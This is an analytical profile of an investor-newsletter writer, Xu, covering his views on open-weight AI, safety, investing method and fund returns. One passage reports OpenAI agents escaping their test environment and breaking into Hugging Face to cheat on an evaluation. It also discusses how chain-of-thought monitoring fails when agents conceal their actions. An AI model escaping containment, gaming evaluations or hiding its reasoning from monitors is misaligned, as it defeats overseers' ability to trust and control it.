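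He took up this problem a few days later with Graham Webster in Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Anyone may use Kimi K3 inside their own company for free, but cloud companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to it. By September, Xu reported, Moonshot was negotiating for up to 30% of the revenue from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Xu and Webster conclude that "with revenue comes regulability". A court might treat downloading a free model as an exchange of information that the government can't easily ban, but a contract with a Chinese company is plainly business, and Washington has several ways to block that. This is a good example of Xu's method, because he needed to understand the engineering, the business and the law to see the problem.

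The forecast will be hard to test because he gives a date but no figures for market share or profit, and almost any result could count as open models doing "fine". He also calls the outcome desirable and says he will argue for it, so the forecast is partly advocacy.

### Safety

Critics of open weights raise an objection that never applied to Android. A developer can't take back a model it has released or watch how people use it, and anyone with some skill can train away the model's refusal to help with, say, a cyberattack. People who worry about catastrophic misuse therefore tend to see the model as what a speaker on a Lawfare podcast called the "primary choke point".

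Xu replied most fully in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed he wrote with Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had been on the China trip. Several media outlets turned it down, so they published it themselves. They concede that the most capable open models are "worth monitoring", but argue that openness mostly makes AI safer because more people can fix bugs and remove unwanted behavior such as censorship, and because companies can keep their data on their own machines. They add that a ban aimed at China would push other countries toward China and hurt American start-ups that rely on Chinese models. They favor more support for American open models instead.

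The points about privacy and start-ups are strong. The argument about bugs works for ordinary software, which programmers can read line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Xu and Lambert don't discuss that a user who can remove censorship can remove safeguards too.

Xu has written very little about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or catastrophic risk. Interconnected's *Archive* lists 100 posts from February 2024 to June 2026, none with a title about either. He does mention the subject in passing. In April 2026, after looking into how companies deploy AI agents, he wrote in Interconnected's *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) that "we are kind of winging it". The researchers he met in China wanted AI to be safe but thought ensuring this was the government's job. He attributed their view to a political system that gives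 ordinary researchers no way to influence policy. They may also have been careful about what they told foreign visitors.

His posts since August 2026 have mostly covered his usual subjects, including data centers, AI talent and Nvidia's rivalry with Anthropic. A post on open source in the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, India and China) opens with a wry remark about whether a "10-ish%" chance of extinction is worth worrying about.

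He was more serious in September, after OpenAI described how its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. Xu called the incident "frightening" and said developers must monitor the chain of thought of every group of agents, even during training and testing. He also hoped it would give American and Chinese officials something concrete to discuss at their upcoming talks on AI.

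This kind of monitoring is sensible, but it can fail if an agent doesn't write down what it is really doing. OpenAI can also monitor only the agents on its own computers, while whoever downloads an open-weight model decides whether to monitor it. Later in the same post, Xu welcomes the new licenses as a way to keep open models going, but he doesn't ask who would monitor them.

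## How does Interconnected Capital invest, and how has it done?

Xu invested his own money before he ran a fund. In his annual letter for 2022, published on Interconnected (2023), he reported a gain of 79.33%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 19.44%. He wrote that he did not manage other people's money and had no plans to do so soon, but he changed his mind before the end of 2023.

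The fund has three possible starting dates. In 2023 Xu began paying an accounting firm to check his returns, and late that year he announced on Interconnected that he was building an "investment partnership (or hedge fund)". Xu (2024), in *Q3 2024 Clock Starts Anew*, explains that he then raised a small round from friends and family, sold all his own positions to put the money into the new fund, and dated its start from October 1, 2024. His annual letter for 2025 on Interconnected (2026) accordingly describes the fund as barely a year old in October 2025. The results for 2023 and most of 2024 are from Xu's investment of his own savings.

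### Technology first, price last

During 2025 Xu settled on a fixed order for his research. He looks first for a technology he thinks will win, then asks whether governments are likely to help or hinder it. Next he studies the companies that sell it, and finally he waits for a good price. He says technology is the cake and geopolitics is the icing that everyone has to get through first. The geopolitical step is fairly new. Interconnected's *Q1 2024 Inner Scorecard* (2024) lists his steps as technology, business model, managers and price, without geopolitics, although he already advertised his White House and GitHub experience as an edge.

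Xu considers a price good if it includes a "margin of safety", value investors' term for the gap between what a share costs and what they think it is worth. This gap protects them if they are partly wrong.

Nebius, a "neocloud" (one of the newer companies that rent out AI chips), is the best worked example. In Interconnected's *Nebius Part 1 The Smooth Developer Operator* (2025), Xu starts by trying the product. Nebius let him sign up with his GitHub account in two or three clicks and gave him a dollar to experiment with, without asking for a credit card. CoreWeave, a better-known rival, asked him to request a meeting, and two others asked for a billing address. He attributed the difference to experience. Most neoclouds started out mining bitcoin or trading on cheap energy, but Nebius had more than 850 engineers and came out of Yandex, a company often called the Google of Russia that had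 run its own cloud.

The Russian connection was the obvious geopolitical problem. After the invasion of Ukraine, Yandex lost its Nasdaq listing and the European Union put its founder, Arkady Volozh, under sanctions. Volozh had to sell the Russian business at half price, and what remained became Nebius. By the time Xu wrote, the EU had lifted the sanctions on Volozh and Nasdaq had allowed trading to resume. Xu expected the Russian past to stop mattering within a year or two, partly because he thought the war might end in 2025. The war didn't end that year, but Nebius prospered.

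Nebius had about $3 billion in cash to build data centers, including $700 million from Nvidia and other investors, who had paid $21 a share in December 2024. That is the only indication of price in the post. In September 2025 Nebius announced a deal with Microsoft worth up to $19.4 billion. The shares closed the next day at $95.67, up 49.34%, according to Xu (2025) in *Nebius*, a diary of the investment for paying subscribers.

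The investment clearly worked, but the engineers and the cash probably mattered more than the free dollar and quick sign-up that Xu cited first. Those can't have mattered much to Microsoft, which was buying computing power on a huge scale.

Intel was his other big success of 2025. In his second-quarter letter, published on Interconnected (2025), Xu divides his holdings into companies that investors poorly understand, such as Nebius, and companies they misunderstand, such as Intel. His rule of thumb for the first group is that fewer than five brokers' analysts publish a price target. Intel had plenty of attention, but he thought investors undervalued its chip designs and factories, and he trusted its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to turn it around. He prefers the first group because he finds it easier to tell people something new than to change their minds.

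### Thirty percent a year for thirty years

Xu's goal is an average return of 30% a year for 30 years, which he calls "30 for 30". If the gains compound, that would multiply money about 2,600 times, turning $10,000 into $26 million. Warren Buffett, whose annual letters Xu openly imitates, has averaged about 20% a year at Berkshire Hathaway. Thirty years at that rate would multiply money about 240 times.

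A simple average return understates the damage that big losses do to a goal like this. A fund that gains 100% one year and loses 50% the next averages 25% a year, but its investors are back where they started. Size would also become a problem, because a fund that began with $10 million would end with $26 billion and could no longer put a large share of its money into a small company that few people had noticed.

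The fund's size is not a worry for now. Xu does not disclose how much the fund manages, but he says it added 18 outside investors in 2025, and that a little more than half of its money at the end of the year came from contributions and the rest from investment gains. He has since closed the fund to new investors, except for strong referrals from existing ones, and plans to spend more time seeking institutional investors. He reached the final interviews for Yale's Prospect Fellowship but did not get a place.

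### The record

A gross return is a fund's gain before the manager takes fees, and a net return is what remains for investors afterwards. In Interconnected's *Q3 2023 Sideway Market Continues with More War* (2023), Xu assumed a management fee of 0.5% and a performance fee of 15% of gains. On those terms, an investor in a fund that doubled would gain roughly 85%. The fund's actual fees may differ.

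Xu usually puts his exact returns in an image of a table and describes them only loosely in the text.

| Period | Return | Before or after fees | Checked by accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79.33% | Not stated | No sign of a check |
| 2023 | 170.13% | After assumed fees | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 33% | Before | No |
| Third quarter of 2025 | "Effectively doubled" | Probably before | No sign of a check |
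| Fourth quarter of 2025 | A steep fall | Before | No |
| All of 2025 | Close to doubling | Before | In progress in April 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Apparently doubled again | Before | No |

The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is the sum of two numbers in Xu's letter. He calculated that the portfolio would have gained about 15% if he had made no trades that quarter, and that his trading added another 18%.

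Xu says the fall at the end of 2025 halved his performance fee for the year. Since that fee is a share of the gains, the year's gain had presumably shrunk from nearly 200% to nearly 100%, a loss of roughly a third in three months. The quarterly figures suggest a slightly smaller loss. A gain of 33% followed by a doubling would multiply money by about 2.7, so if the first quarter was flat, the fund must have lost about 25% in the fourth quarter to finish the year near double.

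Xu had seen the danger of a fall but did not sell. Nebius and Intel had risen sharply without reaching his long-term targets, and he had owned all his shares for less than a year, so selling would have left his investors with large tax bills. He later admitted that some protection against a fall "would have been smart".

Only part of the record is audited. The accounting firm Spicer Jeffries examined the 2023 result, and Xu (2025) says in *2024 Annual Letter* that the firm also audited the 2024 figures. The same letter ends with standard legal text stating that all its figures are unaudited, which Xu probably forgot to change. Both years' results are net of hypothetical fees, because for most of that time he had no clients to charge. The 2024 figures include the fund's first three months with outside money. The quarterly results in his free letters since then are gross and unaudited, including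 those for the second quarter of 2026, when the fund apparently doubled. The July 2026 letter marks one net figure as audited but doesn't specify the period.

An audit can confirm the gains, but not whether they came from skill or luck. The record covers only a few years, and with most of the money in a handful of related companies, one or two good choices can account for the whole record. Xu wrote in his 2022 letter that a single year's results are almost no help in predicting future ones.

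As of mid-November 2026, Interconnected's front page listed no third-quarter letter. Xu had published each of the previous two third-quarter letters by early November.

### How long-only is it?

At the end of June 2026, the fund held shares in Intel, Nebius and three other companies: Ciena, which makes optical networking equipment; Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories; and Ouster, which makes laser sensors. It also held a good deal of cash, as well as put options on Applied Materials and the chip designer Arm.

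A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price for a limited time. Someone who owns a $100 share might pay $3 for the right to sell it at $90. If the price falls to $60, the owner can still sell at $90 and loses $13, including the cost of the option, instead of $40. If the price rises, the $3 is the cost of insurance. Xu took the idea from Yale's investment office, which used put options and short sales to protect its gains on the drinks company Snapple. In a short sale, an investor borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply.

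The puts on Applied Materials fit this description, since the fund owned the shares. The Arm puts are harder to explain, and Xu doesn't explain them in his letter. The fund had owned Arm shares in March, but they were not on the June list, so the puts apparently weren't protecting shares it still held. They could be a plain bet against Arm. More likely they were indirect insurance for the fund's Intel investment, because both companies benefit from demand for the same kind of chip and their shares would probably fall together if that demand disappointed. Xu had also complained that Arm's price was volatile because SoftBank owned about 90% of the company, leaving few shares to trade.

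"Long-only" has always been a loose description of Xu's portfolio. He used the term in his letter for the third quarter of 2023, a quarter in which he sold short two software companies, MongoDB and Cloudflare. In the same letter he wrote that he had a "long bias", which is more accurate. He thought very few companies deserved to trade at more than 15 times their annual sales when interest rates were high, and both short sales made money within the quarter. He has also held call options, which gain value when a share rises but can expire worthless.

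### Forecasts for 2025

Xu (2024) named API platforms, databases and neoclouds as three promising areas for the coming year in *2025*, a December 2024 post for subscribers. API platforms are services that programmers can build into their own software, such as Twilio's for sending text messages. A year later, Xu wrote that he had been right about only one of the three, which he called "a failing grade on any exam". He didn't say which one, but it was surely neoclouds, given what happened to Nebius.

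The post's full title was "Year of (Software) Picks and Shovels", and Xu was wrong about software. In January 2025 the fund held GitLab, Elastic and Twilio. By July he had concluded that AI coding agents would change how people write and run all software and that the existing suppliers might not benefit, and he had sold most of his cloud software holdings.

The fund still nearly doubled that year. It had large positions in its winners, one of which, Intel, was outside Xu's three areas. Counting his right and wrong forecasts is therefore a poor way to predict how much money he will make, but it is still a fair test of how well he understands the industry as a whole.

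### Chips and guardrails in 2026

Xu named two opportunities and two risks for 2026. The first opportunity was growing demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. Training a large model repeats the same kind of multiplication, which suits specialized chips called GPUs. An AI agent does many different things, such as searching the web, reading files and working with other agents, and CPUs handle that variety better.

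In his first-quarter letter, published on Interconnected in April 2026, Xu wrote that the forecast had come true "rather quickly". He had bought more Intel and started the position in Arm. He deserves credit for acting on the forecast, but it was hardly a long-range prediction, since Intel had said before he published it in February that it couldn't make enough server CPUs to meet demand.

The other opportunity was in "guardrails" for agents. An agent's output is probabilistic, so no one can guarantee what it will do. Xu reasoned that before large companies deployed agents, they would want software with fixed rules and a record of every action, which he called a necessity. In February he owned a small stake in UiPath, which sells software for automating office tasks, but said he didn't have much conviction in it. By April he had sold all his software shares. His software investments had lost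 2.45%, though he doesn't say whether that is a percentage of the fund or of the money he put into software.

Xu explained that even the largest companies, such as a Fortune 500 bank, were deploying AI agents without the guardrails he had expected. Boards and senior executives wanted more AI quickly, and managers thought they could handle the risks of each use while they waited for better tools. He also decided that start-ups or the AI labs themselves would probably build the best guardrails, which left little for the older companies whose shares he could buy. Meanwhile, investors were selling software shares every time Anthropic released a new feature.

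Xu may have been right that companies need guardrails but wrong that they would pay for them first. That is still an investing mistake, because he was betting on what companies would do.

One of Xu's two risks was "quiet resisting", meaning that employees who fear for their jobs would give AI agents bad reviews in company surveys. He hasn't reported any result in his letters since. It would be hard to test, because bad reviews could also mean the agents were bad. Xu suggests looking at usage logs instead, which would help.

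### The data center dashboard

The second risk was that data centers would become a "punching bag" for both parties in the midterm elections. Xu had noticed that Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida, were both speaking out against them. He warned that a few city councils could slow construction by temporarily banning new data centers.

He used Anthropic's Claude to help build a dashboard that tracks these bans. It covers moratoriums from January 2023 onward and relies mostly on local news, since national outlets miss many decisions by small governments. Users can watch the bans spread on a map, add competitive elections to it, see how long each ban lasts and check the sources in a table. Interconnected's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag AI Data Centers* (2026) counted 37 active moratoriums at the end of March, most of them one-year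 pauses. The most common reasons were zoning, general opposition from residents, and water and energy use.

In his April letter Xu reported 44 counties with active bans, of which 26 had voted for Donald Trump and 17 for Kamala Harris. He doesn't account for the remaining county, or explain how this count relates to the 37 moratoriums. The original post also doesn't explain why Michigan, Georgia and Virginia lead the list of states in one place, while Kansas and Indiana have the most active moratoriums in another. The first list may include proposals.

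Xu took the county figures as proof that the opposition was "squarely bipartisan". They do show bans in both Trump and Harris counties. But in 2024 Trump won more than four-fifths of all American counties and only 59% of those on Xu's list, so Harris counties were overrepresented. This may only reflect where companies want to build.

His explanation for the bans is partly convincing. He argues that politicians have drawn so many districts to favor one party that the real contest is the primary, where candidates agree on most things and need a loud issue to stand out. But every ban in force at the time came from a county or a smaller local government, and politicians don't redraw county borders before elections. His comparison with free trade is more convincing. AI's benefits are spread thinly across millions of people, while a few towns have to live with the construction, so the towns have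 more reason to organize.

The opposition grew faster than Xu expected. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) reported in August that New York had paused large new projects and that politicians had introduced restrictions in dozens of other states, often with support from both parties.

The effect on construction has been much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of data centers in October, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. So Xu was right about the politics, but his warning about supply has not yet come true. He had told his investors in July that he didn't consider the bans a major concern over three years, since most would expire in 2027 and companies could build abroad. In Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could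 Pop the Bubble*, he was more worried about timing, because companies were starting to borrow heavily for data centers and needed the revenue to arrive before the debts piled up.

### Skin in the game

When he announced the fund, Xu argued that investing gives him "skin in the game" in the subjects he writes about. The argument has some merit, because if he is wrong about Intel he loses money, which a commentator would not, and has to report the loss to his investors. His accounts of the cloud software mistake and the guardrails bet are franker than most commentators' reviews of their own predictions.

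The same stake gives him a reason to persuade people. He wrote in July 2025 that an investment in a poorly understood company needs "a lot of educating" to succeed, and that a misunderstood one needs "convincing and correcting". His newsletter does both. Owning a stock may make him slower to see, or to publish, the case against it. That is more likely than manipulation, which is not a serious worry because Nebius and Intel are too large for one newsletter to move their prices much.

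The dashboard raises the same question. Xu says it led directly to investment decisions that strengthened his portfolio, so the journalists who cite it are using an investor's research tool. They can at least check its sources. His opinions about the bans are harder to separate from his holdings. In his September 2026 post on Interconnected, he held up Nebius as a model and wrote that moratoriums might weed out speculative neoclouds. That would benefit a fund that owns Nebius, though it might also be good for towns.

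Xu discloses more than he has to. He names his holdings in his quarterly letters, and his 2025 post on Nebius told readers that the fund owned it. In 2023 he disclosed his two short sales, noting that even the much larger funds that must file their holdings with regulators mostly don't disclose such quick trades. But his lists don't give the size of each position, and readers can't see most trades until the next letter, if at all. A reader asked about this under the July 2026 letter. Two of the 2025 letters are for paying subscribers only, including *Q3 2025 Update* (Xu, 2025), which covers the quarter when the fund doubled.
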